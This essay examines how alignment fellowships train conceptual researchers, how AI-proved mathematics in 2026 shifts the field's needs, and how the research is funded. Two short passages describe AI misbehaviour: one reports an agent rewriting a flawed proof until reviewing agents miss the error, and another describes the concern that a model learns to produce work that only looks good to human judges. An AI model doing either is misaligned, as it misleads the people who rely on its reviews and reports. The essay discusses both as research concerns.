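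The theory track also covers more than conceptual alignment. MATS says fellows in the track can work on agent foundations or join the Alignment Research Center, but they can also study the inner workings of neural networks, defend AI systems against attack, or ask whether AI systems have moral status. Abram Demski, the agent foundations mentor, looks for skill in philosophy as well as mathematics, because a strong mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to see which theorems are interesting.

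PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Its first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors, and it planned a cohort of about the same size for Cape Town this winter (PIBBSS, 2026). Of the twelve people PIBBSS lists in its 2024 cohort, only two had projects that were clearly conceptual alignment research. Magdalena Wache worked on the mathematics of cause and effect between different levels of description, and Mateusz Bagiński worked on what drives a mind to pursue goals. A few others worked on learning theory or consciousness. Most of the rest studied current AI models, and one was a journalist.

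Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, starts by teaching people in its Intensive, a course of about a month. It selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026), and admitted 16 of 40 to the first course in April 2026. Participants who do well can go on to Iliad's mentored three-month fellowship, so the organisers can see how they work before choosing them as fellows. Later that year, Iliad added three more fellowship cohorts because it had so many good applicants (Iliad, 2026). It's too early to know what any of the cohorts will achieve.

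Plenty of people want to do this work, but it's hard to tell from an application who will be good at it. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another analysis of the programme's records, found that information in the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. This is partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so the comparison leaves out most applicants with low scores.

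Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even after the programme partly centralised its selection. The analysis concludes that the quality of applicants matters more than the selection method. But mentors may rate fellows relative to what they have come to expect, which would keep the average flat even if quality changed. The ratings also cover the whole programme, which is mostly empirical.

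### Refine's search for new directions

Conjecture's programme, Refine, tried to train people to choose their own research directions. Adam Shimi ran it for three months in 2022 with five participants. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing them up. Shimi was meant to be a generalist mentor who could criticise almost any approach without steering participants towards a favourite one, which would also save specialists' time.

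Refine aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the result 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these ideas weren't radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

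Shimi blamed the recruitment, the selection and the programme itself. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already discussed alignment, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. Participants needed to be eager to start, able to cope with working alone, good at generating ideas and willing to change their minds, but each was weak in at least one of these. Shimi also thought the programme should have begun with a survey of current research and exercises in finding holes in people's models of the problem. Without these, the mentor spent a lot of effort translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

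The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers thought they had come to understand the problem deeply, though some participants already worked in the field. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most of them to make relevant contributions eventually. One, Linda Linsefors, was mentoring newcomers at another programme four years later.

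Somebody who later discussed Refine with Shimi thought the measure was too harsh, because even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce a new direction and its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. This person also thought three months was clearly too short, but warned that a longer programme could hold back people who would have done better on their own. Someone else in the discussion suggested asking established researchers whether each person in the programme seemed to be on the way to a promising direction.

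The arithmetic supports the first criticism. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of finding a radically new direction, which would be an extraordinary record, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that all five failed. A result of 0 out of 5 is good evidence that the programme doesn't succeed with half its participants, but it can't distinguish a very good programme from a useless one.

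Conjecture didn't run Refine again. Shimi had come to doubt the program's goal, because training new people to find research directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi preferred to work on that question directly.

### A month of peer teaching

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, had thirty participants and no required output. Its organisers believe that alignment researchers still lack adequate concepts for minds and values, and that most fellowships make this worse. A fellow who has to produce something within a few months will usually adopt an existing framing of the problem, since there isn't time to question it.

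AFFINE moved away from the usual arrangement of mentor and pupil because its organisers thought there were too few good mentors and that working under one doesn't encourage the independence a future leader needs. Instead, participants taught each other, using an app to list topics they were willing to explain so that others could book sessions to learn about them. The organisers also hoped that explaining an idea would force people to rethink it.

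The participants took a while to believe that nobody was judging their output. At first they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and produce it. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything they could make much headway on in a month. Participants then spent much of their time arguing at whiteboards, which the organisers considered the most valuable part.

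AFFINE still involved experienced people, however. It lists 19 mentors, including Demski, Kosoy, Linsefors and Bagiński, though some came for only part of the month or spoke remotely. For future seminars, the organisers want to give each participant more unscheduled time and a mentor as a point of contact.

Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment, and 8 for its expected long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers say that the numbers don't matter.

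They are right to be cautious, because the people giving the ratings had chosen to spend a month doing this, and nobody compared them with similar people who did not attend. Pivotal Research, whose fellowship relies on matching each fellow with a suitable mentor, also scores 9.1 for recommendation, but it warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact. Refine's participants all recommended it highly too, although it missed its target completely. Since three such different programmes all pleased their participants, we can't use ratings to judge which method produces better researchers. A good measure of AFFINE's success would be whether any of the thirty participants starts a direction that other people later find worth pursuing, and a month is far too short to find out.

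### The jobs that come afterwards

In early 2024, MATS asked 31 people, including senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations, whom they wanted to hire. Its report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), divides researchers into three types. *Connectors* are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and use their own ideas to choose which experiments to run. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from the results. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other people more productive. Connectors are the closest match to people who choose their own research directions, although MATS's examples, such as Paul Christiano, mostly also do some empirical work.

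Hardly anybody wanted to hire connectors. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted iterators to run their long backlogs of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff mainly needed amplifiers. Those with fewer than ten had usually formed around one connector's idea and had little use for a second connector, which is consistent with Soares's failed attempts to get two leaders to share a direction. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. A contributor to the report commented that interviewees often asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors.

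People who planned to work independently faced a similar problem. Funders told MATS they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather receive proposals on a few existing directions than on many speculative new ones.

A commenter objected that asking current organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This seems right, because the field might badly need ten new directions even if no existing organisation would pay anyone to start one. MATS deliberately said little about the need for new organisations, so its interviews are evidence about vacancies at existing ones, not about what would help the field most.

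Demand may be changing. When MATS interviewed another 23 people in late 2025, most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. But MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report had held up, and the organisations' expectations don't commit them to hiring more connectors.

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In an earlier MATS survey, 29 per cent of the 72 alumni who replied were doing alignment research independently, but fewer than half of the alumni surveyed replied. Neither figure separates conceptual from empirical work, so someone who came to study what a goal is, gave up and moved to testing chatbots would still count towards the 80 per cent.

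### The pull of tractable problems

Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this is what usually happens. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He gets some small results that everybody can see, so he feels encouraged and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether the results matter.

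An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and each year 60 per cent of the first group give up but only 10 per cent of the second. After three years, about three people are still working on the hard problems and 36 on the tractable ones. The share of researchers working on hard problems has fallen from half to 8 per cent, even though the two groups were equally able and nobody decided that the hard problems were unimportant.

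Wentworth thinks there is also a psychological cause. In his account, newcomers glimpse the central difficulty, see no way to begin, and switch to something easier within seconds. They justify the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that today's work will help us build AI systems that can solve the rest.

He proposes recruiting different people. He says that physicists tend to see ways to approach the hard problems immediately, and that the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He doesn't think a short course can replace years of technical study, and he blames the field's reliance on university clubs that attract fairly typical science students. He also wants the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing one doesn't draw them back to easier work.

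Wentworth assumes, without arguing for it in the post, that most current research avoids the problems that matter. Anyone who expects companies to align AI by improving it step by step will think Bob is doing what he should. Wentworth accepts that the selection effect would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones.

The psychological claim is hard to test because it treats any reason for simplifying a problem as a possible excuse. Researchers also simplify hard problems to make them precise. The work on FairBot, for example, began by reducing trust between AI systems to a game with two moves. Testing the claim would require a way to tell useful simplifications from evasions without first assuming that Wentworth is right.

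The evidence on ability is mixed too. Wentworth relies on impressions of physicists, especially those at a theory conference, who had presumably come because they liked hard theoretical problems. Conjecture took nearly the opposite view when it designed Refine, pointing out that much good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy. PIBBSS's 2024 fellows were more senior than the previous year's, yet they did more work on present-day AI systems. This suggests that experienced scientists can also drift towards tractable problems, though it is only one small cohort and the choice of mentors may explain the difference.

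Bob may also return to a hard problem later. MATS observed that iterators with enough experience often do well in roles meant for connectors. Similarly, Thurston noticed that an early success in mathematics gave people the confidence and attention to do much more. Several years of modest results could prepare someone well for a hard problem, or could lead to a comfortable career without ever working on one. Nobody seems to have tracked enough researchers like Bob to say which is more common.

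### Which shortage matters most

The programmes use a lot of mentors for their size.

| Programme | Participants | Mentors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 months |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 20 | 14 | 12 weeks |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 10–12 weeks |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 30 | 19 | 1 month |

But each mentor may not give much time. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentors, and those at the Alignment Research Center sometimes get two or three. That comes to 10 to 36 hours per fellow. If 50 conceptual researchers each took two fellows a year, they could help 100 newcomers get started, which would roughly double the field. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a 2022 PIBBSS survey thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

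Supervising new researchers later on is the greater burden. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 said that technical organisations had too few senior staff to supervise junior ones, so the organisations hired only people who needed very little supervision. This shortage is probably the main limit for anyone who wants to join an existing research direction.

For people who might start their own direction, time and incentives look more important. MATS found that connectors often need a long time before they produce anything useful, and that experts usually recognise a good one only after weeks of conversation. Even three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow is independent or works well only under close supervision. Developing an idea can also take much longer than a fellowship. Einstein, for example, took eight years to find the equations of general relativity. When the fellowship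 ends, the newcomer has to persuade an employer or funder to pay for an unfinished idea, and in 2024 most employers and funders wanted something else. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80 per cent of the fellows who apply for one, but even that may be too short.

Incentives from outside a training program can also affect how its fellows share their work. PIBBSS thought 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress, but was disappointed by how little they had written up by the end. It suspected that many were aiming for papers that would help their academic careers, and that this delayed sharing their ideas with other alignment researchers.

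Selection probably matters less as a separate problem. If nobody can tell from an application who will be able to set research directions, a better application form won't help much, and the practical answer is to give more people more time to show what they can do. The evidence for this judgement is thin, because nobody has published cohort-by-cohort outcomes for people who wanted to do conceptual work.

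MATS could start to collect such evidence at little expense. In summer 2026 it put 63 applicants on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. If it asked both those who got a place and those who never did, after one, three and five years, what problem they were working on, it could estimate how much the fellowship itself contributes. Choosing at random between borderline applicants would make the comparison fairer.

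Other comparisons would help to separate the causes. If mentors are the main limit, fellows who get more of a mentor's time should be more likely to start a lasting direction. If selection is the main limit, nearly all the successes should come from a few people whom experts identified early, however much support the others received. To test time and incentives, a funder could offer some fellows one year's salary and others three, and require regular results for half the grants of each length. If fellows with three years did better both with and without that requirement, time would be the problem. If fellows without the requirement kept working on hard problems while the others gave them up, incentives would be the problem.

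Any such study would need many more people than Refine had. Suppose one programme turns 2 per cent of its participants into researchers who choose their own directions, and another turns 10 per cent. With five participants each, both would most likely produce none. With 50 each, the first would produce one on average and the second five, and the second would produce fewer than two only about 3 per cent of the time.

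## How AI-assisted mathematics changes the need for researchers

AI systems took over much of the work of proving things in 2026. Most plans for bringing mathematicians into alignment assume that the field is short of people who can do this work, so the case for adding researchers now depends more on the other things they do.

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that they couldn't reliably add two numbers three years earlier. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By February 2026, models could solve more than half of ten questions that mathematicians had taken from their own research, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

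AI then began to help settle famous problems. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's Claude model. This conjecture concerns rules, built only from additions and multiplications, that move every point of a space to a new position. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches the space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number has the same nonzero value everywhere, you can always work back from the new position to the old one. In Alpöge's example, the number is −2 everywhere, but three different points end up in the same place, so you can't tell where you started (Fortune, 2026).

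In September, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers, after working on it with Claude for about 41 days. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that the machine-checkable version of the proof is 17 million lines long.

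*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suggestion some people make that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. If that were true, it would matter for alignment, because a guarantee about every AI system of some kind needs a general proof, whereas a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching.

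OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 problems, has nearly the same proportion of counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78, or 21 per cent. The two counts overlap, so they don't confirm each other independently, but both make the suggestion unlikely. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. A result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt.

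Somebody had already written down nearly all of these problems, which often took skill. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of them, worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Few alignment questions have had even this much attention.

### Who did what in one proof

One result shows which parts of the work still needed a person. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several AI agents work on a problem, review each other's drafts and ask the user for help when they get stuck. Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, tried it on a question about finite groups.

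You can describe a group by naming some basic moves and listing rules for them. For example, one move, *a*, with the rule that doing it three times changes nothing, gives a group with three elements. Without the rule, each repetition of *a* would give a new element, so the group would be infinite. The question, from a collection of open problems called the Kourovka Notebook, was whether every finite group has a description in which dropping *any* rule makes the group infinite.

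Lackenby typed the question into the system. The system confirmed what the question meant, then started one line of work to prove that the answer was yes and another to prove that it was no. One agent wrote a program to search for descriptions that fail the test, and the program found two. A simple description that fails has two rules: doing *a* four times changes nothing, and doing it six times also changes nothing. Together, the rules give a group with two elements, and dropping either one leaves a larger but still finite group.

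Such examples don't settle the question, because the same group may have a better description. This group does, and the only rule in that description is that doing *a* twice changes nothing. The agent in charge recognised the difficulty and planned to stop at a sharper conjecture. But when it sent its report for review, a reviewing agent spotted a method for proving that the answer was yes, and the agent in charge switched to writing up that method.

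Another check found a flaw, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway and saw a "really, really clever proof strategy". From the reviewer's criticism, he realised that he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the repair, and the system wrote out a complete proof. Lackenby then generalised the result, added examples and sent it back for a final review, which found two small mistakes.

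The AI supplied the main idea and found what was wrong with it. Lackenby chose the question, saw that the failed proof was worth saving, and repaired it. He thought the system worked best for people who already knew the area, which suggests that a newcomer using it would have discarded the failed proof.

Zheng and colleagues chose this case because it was a success, and say that other mathematicians found the system less useful. The case may also already be out of date. The paper appeared in May, and by October a single prompt was usually enough to produce the results OpenAI released. Someone like Lackenby might still help with the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress, but nobody has reported trying this systematically.

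A smaller case in the same paper may matter more for how fast a field can move. The system let another user, S. Rezchikov, find out sooner that an approach he was exploring didn't work. He said he could easily have spent a week "dreaming about what was there". Adding people doesn't shorten the minimum time that a research direction needs, but AI might if much of that time is spent on dead ends.

### Has AI invented any concepts?

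Conceptual alignment needs new definitions and theories more than proofs, so it would be useful to know whether AI can supply the definitions and theories. The clearest cases so far are of AI supplying new techniques. The Decoder reports that a week after OpenAI published its result on unit distances, human researchers adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture.

The October release included a major step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is that certain points, called zeros, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model used a new sieve to rule them out from an eighth of the strip's width on each side, and four other papers in the release cite the result. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech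 and colleagues quote one reader who found "nothing much" original in it.

Other results reused old ideas in surprising places. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a geometric space with a layered object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

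In another case, OpenAI's model proved a result without a definition that mathematicians had been looking for. They have known since 1970 that no computer program can tell, for every equation built from additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They got stuck on the same question for fractions because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers using only facts about fractions. The model proved that no program can do this for fractions either. Deligne had similarly finished proving the Weil conjectures without the steps that Grothendieck thought necessary. Some of the concepts alignment researchers are looking for may turn out to be unnecessary too.

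None of these cases involves a new basic concept like Grothendieck's schemes, which changed what algebraic geometry was about. This is only weak evidence that AI can't produce one, because the record is a few months long and it took many people more than a decade to show what schemes could do. Nobody is measuring this ability well, either. The mathematicians who run First Proof, the February test with ten research questions, wrote that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce useful definitions or frameworks, so their second round again covered only proofs.

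Another reason for caution about using AI to multiply research directions is that its approaches may be too similar. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that AI models differ in approach much less than human mathematicians do. Trammell worried that a hundred copies of Einstein would share Einstein's biases, and a hundred copies of Claude working on the meaning of "goal" could likewise share Claude's.

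### The argument that cheap proofs favour safety

In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued on LessWrong that alignment researchers should prepare for a sudden abundance of proofs. Kumar predicted that by early 2027 an OpenAI model would be better than almost any human expert at proving any well-specified statement, and by November that prediction looked cautious, if anything.

The argument starts from the claim that AI is getting better at mathematics faster than at automating AI research. If so, people's ability to verify what AI systems do should, for a time, grow faster than the systems' power. Alignment researchers could use that time to obtain guarantees that used to be impractical, but hardly anyone was building tools that could turn, say, $100 million of computing power into mathematics relevant to safety.

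On this view, theory should help safety more than it helps companies build powerful AI, because companies can try many things and keep whatever works, while a method for controlling a superintelligent system may have to work the first time. One reply was that the difference may be smaller than this suggests, since a full theory of how neural networks learn might also help companies train them faster.

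The more damaging replies were about what anyone would ask the AI to prove. One person knew of basically no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with the dangers of advanced AI. They compared alignment with economics and physics, where very few precise mathematical problems have answers that would excite researchers. In all these subjects, reducing a question to a precise problem is usually most of the work. But they added that finding just one pivotal problem that could be made precise would be enough.

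Someone else placed the difficulty even earlier, when researchers work out which concepts they need. An AI could be superhuman at proving theorems and still be poor at this. People might not notice for a while, because the weakness would show up only in problems that the AI failed to solve and human mathematicians later solved.

Most of the open problems in Levine's survey concern things somebody has already defined, which supports the objectors. Tao (2026) explains why adding more problems wouldn't necessarily help. Anyone can invent an unlimited number of open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but we would learn nothing from solving nearly all of them. Tao thinks AI is now using up the fruitful ones and compares the result to a country surrounded by sea that runs short of drinking water.

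Kumar answered that people can test definitions much faster when proofs are easy to produce. An AI could search for an afternoon for cases like the idle program, which satisfy a proposed definition but shouldn't, and the researcher could revise the definition and try again the next day. Kumar accepted that this wouldn't help with every question. People might soon be able to state precisely what it means to split a neural network into working parts, but the question of how reliably different minds would converge on good values is much further from being stated precisely.

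Kumar's picture of how definitions develop matches what mathematicians report. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes research as guessing at small results, trying to prove them to find out why they are wrong, and gradually "carving out the right definitions". If people find definitions this way, making results easier to prove should also help them formulate definitions faster. But Anderson is also describing how mathematicians learn to find definitions, and a student who sends every guess to a machine may never acquire the skill.

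The objectors seem right about the present, because alignment has few precise problems worth solving. Kumar's answer makes it plausible that AI will help researchers find more such problems, though much less than it has helped them prove things faster.

### How much faster would the whole process be?

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) divides research into four kinds of work and tries to estimate how much AI will speed up each.

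- Carrying out a task that somebody has specified, such as proving a small result when the strategy is clear.
- Open-ended technical work, such as finding a new proof strategy.
- Turning a vague worry into a precise question.
- Deciding which directions are worth pursuing.

In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all the specified work on current AI models within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected AI to make people perhaps twice as fast at turning worries into questions, mainly by helping them brainstorm, with no larger speedup within 18 months. An AI can suggest twenty ways to define deception, but a person still has to judge which one captures the danger. Africa also reports that three of the five research agendas under consideration explicitly state that the right precise questions hadn't been found. On this account, the field needs senior people with good judgement much more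 than people to carry out their plans.

Suppose a theoretical result takes ten months. A researcher spends five finding the right statement and four proving it, and an experienced reader spends one judging whether it matters. If AI cuts the proof to a day, the total falls to about six months. If AI also halves the time spent finding the statement, it falls to three and a half.

The researcher now produces 3.4 results a year instead of 1.2. A full-time reader who could keep up with ten researchers can now keep up with only three or four. So unless AI also makes the reader faster, making proofs easier to produce reduces the number of researchers each experienced person can support. The field would still get far more done, but its shortage of readers would get worse.

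Africa's forecasts deserve some scepticism. Africa predicted that well-scoped mathematics would lag behind experimental work by another 6 to 12 months and be automated in 2027 or early 2028. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem six months after that forecast. Africa did say that progress could come in sudden bursts, and that the evidence about formulation was thin because there seemed to be no good test of formulation. The estimate that AI will only double the speed of formulation could be as wrong as the one for mathematics.

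### Three ways of judging research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect formulation to remain harder for AI. He sorts research by how people judge the results.

The easiest kind, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", involves checking whether a measurement improved. Some alignment research is like this. The New Claw Times (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed human researchers, closing 97 per cent of a measured performance gap in five days for $18,000.

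Carlsmith uses "normal science" for fields such as physics, biology and mathematics, where people have strong, well-established ways of checking claims. They ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs settle little, so people have to rely on thinking about the question. Philosophy is a typical example, and philosophers have a much worse record of reaching agreement than scientists and mathematicians.

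How clever a piece of work is doesn't affect whether it counts as conceptual research. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, since other people could check its predictions and mathematics.

Carlsmith uses "conceptual" more narrowly than is usual in alignment, where the term includes mathematical theory. Under Carlsmith's definition, the proof that two FairBots cooperate is normal science, while the claim that their game captures what matters about trust between real AI systems is conceptual research. Most of AI's success in 2026 was in normal science, so it is much weaker evidence of how well AI can do conceptual research.

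Carlsmith nevertheless hopes to automate conceptual research eventually, by first using AI for the kinds of research that people can check. AI systems could do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluating other AI systems. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still judge, and use the result to estimate its performance on problems that nobody can judge. One reader objected that the model might learn to produce work that only looks good to people. It would then do well on the problems people can judge and fail on the rest, as in the ELK problem.

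John Wentworth raised a different objection, that normal science depends on conceptual work throughout. He had wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals after releasing them, but some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same two answers. Wentworth thinks the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, rather than how long reabsorption takes. Noticing this requires asking whether an experiment measures what people think it does, which an AI trained only on tests and proofs might not learn to do.

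Carlsmith replied that once an AI has suggested such an explanation, people can test it with further experiments, and that companies will want AI that is good at this kind of thinking because ordinary science needs it. Wentworth answered that people can usually check a flaw that an AI points out, but not its assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that researchers trying to make AI more powerful face the same difficulty, so it isn't a special reason for pessimism about alignment.

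Wentworth's second argument seems especially serious for alignment because a single omission can ruin a theory. Suppose an AI proves that a system never deceives its users, under a definition of deception that covers only false statements. Even if the proof is correct, the system could still mislead people by withholding information. A company that relies on this proof could lose control of its system, which is more serious than losing some money by designing a slower chip than it could have.

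According to another comment in the same discussion, wrong scientific theories are eventually abandoned because even people with poor judgement have to accept overwhelming evidence. In philosophy, wrong ideas can survive indefinitely, and the people who hold them can get senior posts and hire others like themselves. If that is right, adding people to the part of alignment that nobody can check might make judgement there worse over time.

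### When output outruns readers

Mathematicians are already struggling with the volume of new work, even though computers can check many of their proofs. Submissions to arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post papers, doubled in some areas in less than a year, according to *Q* (2026), an analysis of how far AI has accelerated discovery. The value of the extra papers is hard to judge.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, and described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions across all subjects still rose from 40,363 in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, to 42,152 in October. A cap on each person can't hold down the total if more people submit, since about 21,000 people sending two papers each would reach October's figure.

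arXiv's moderators don't check whether papers are right. They decide only whether a paper is suitable for the site, and even this light form of judging had become too much for them. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which criticises a Caltech event where participants would use $2 million of AI credits to attack open problems, complains that mathematicians then have to verify the results, explain them and sometimes discredit them, without pay or acknowledgement.

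Machine-checked proof removes some of this burden. About 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete proof in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what people think it means, but this can be easy. The statement of the partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's library, so any specialist can read it in a few minutes. Alignment researchers have no standard library of definitions for goals, honesty or control, so they would have to argue about every line of a formal statement.

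Understanding takes longer than checking, and Tao calls it "subjective and human-paced" (quoted in Panidapu, *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*). In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results, but only if they come to understand them. People might accept leaving the understanding to AI as well for a theorem about prime numbers, but that would be risky for a theory meant for judging whether AI can be trusted.

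AI reviewers could help, as one did when it found the flaw in Lackenby's proof. But Zheng and colleagues also noticed a rare failure in which an agent that can't repair an argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer see the mistake. People also struggle to find the mistake in such arguments. Lean would reject the result in mathematics, but only another careful reader can check an argument about whether a definition captures the right danger.

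### Which people the field needs now

In 2024, a funder who wanted to strengthen alignment theory could reasonably have hired twenty good mathematicians to prove senior researchers' conjectures. That now looks like a poor use of money, at least for precisely stated conjectures. AI is also reducing the need for people to search the literature, test small cases and check proofs line by line. People may be needed somewhat longer to repair promising arguments that have failed, as Lackenby did, though this depends on knowing the area well.

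The field now has more use for people who can find the right statement, notice that a definition has left something out, or decide which of two hundred pages of AI-written problems deserve attention. It also needs people who can explain a long AI-written proof to everyone else, as Thurston did with his own ideas about three-dimensional spaces, though they will have the added difficulty of explaining a proof they didn't think of themselves.

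Mathematical training is still useful for all of this, because a person who can't follow the proof about FairBot will struggle to see what it leaves out. But a recruiter should care less about how many hard theorems candidates have proved and more about whether they can criticise a definition, which is harder to test in an application.

These conclusions could quickly become out of date. Only sixteen months passed between the Olympiad results of July 2025 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AI improved as fast at formulating questions, someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2027 to learn that skill would probably finish after it had stopped being scarce. An early sign of this would be alignment researchers adopting a definition proposed by an AI because it explained something their own could not.

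## What funders can do

Funders have far more money to spend in late 2026 than they did two years earlier. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker that mostly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and helping the field grow, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

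The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders. Its figures, many of which are guesses, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. These totals don't separate conceptual from empirical research, so individual grants are a better guide to how much funding conceptual research receives.

The largest grant went to Sequent, which has renamed itself Resolution. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Some will be engineers and experimentalists, but the organisation could still become nearly as large as the whole field of conceptual alignment is now.

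Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and complexity theory, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*.

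Other funders are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, mostly to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has grown to about £30 million. Its awards are typically £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which says that OpenAI's contribution funds more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. Another British government body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched a £59 million programme in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

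### The money that may be coming

People who expect much larger sums usually rely on Ransohoff's (2026) prediction, in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, that AI wealth would soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable spending. The calculation starts with three pools of money.

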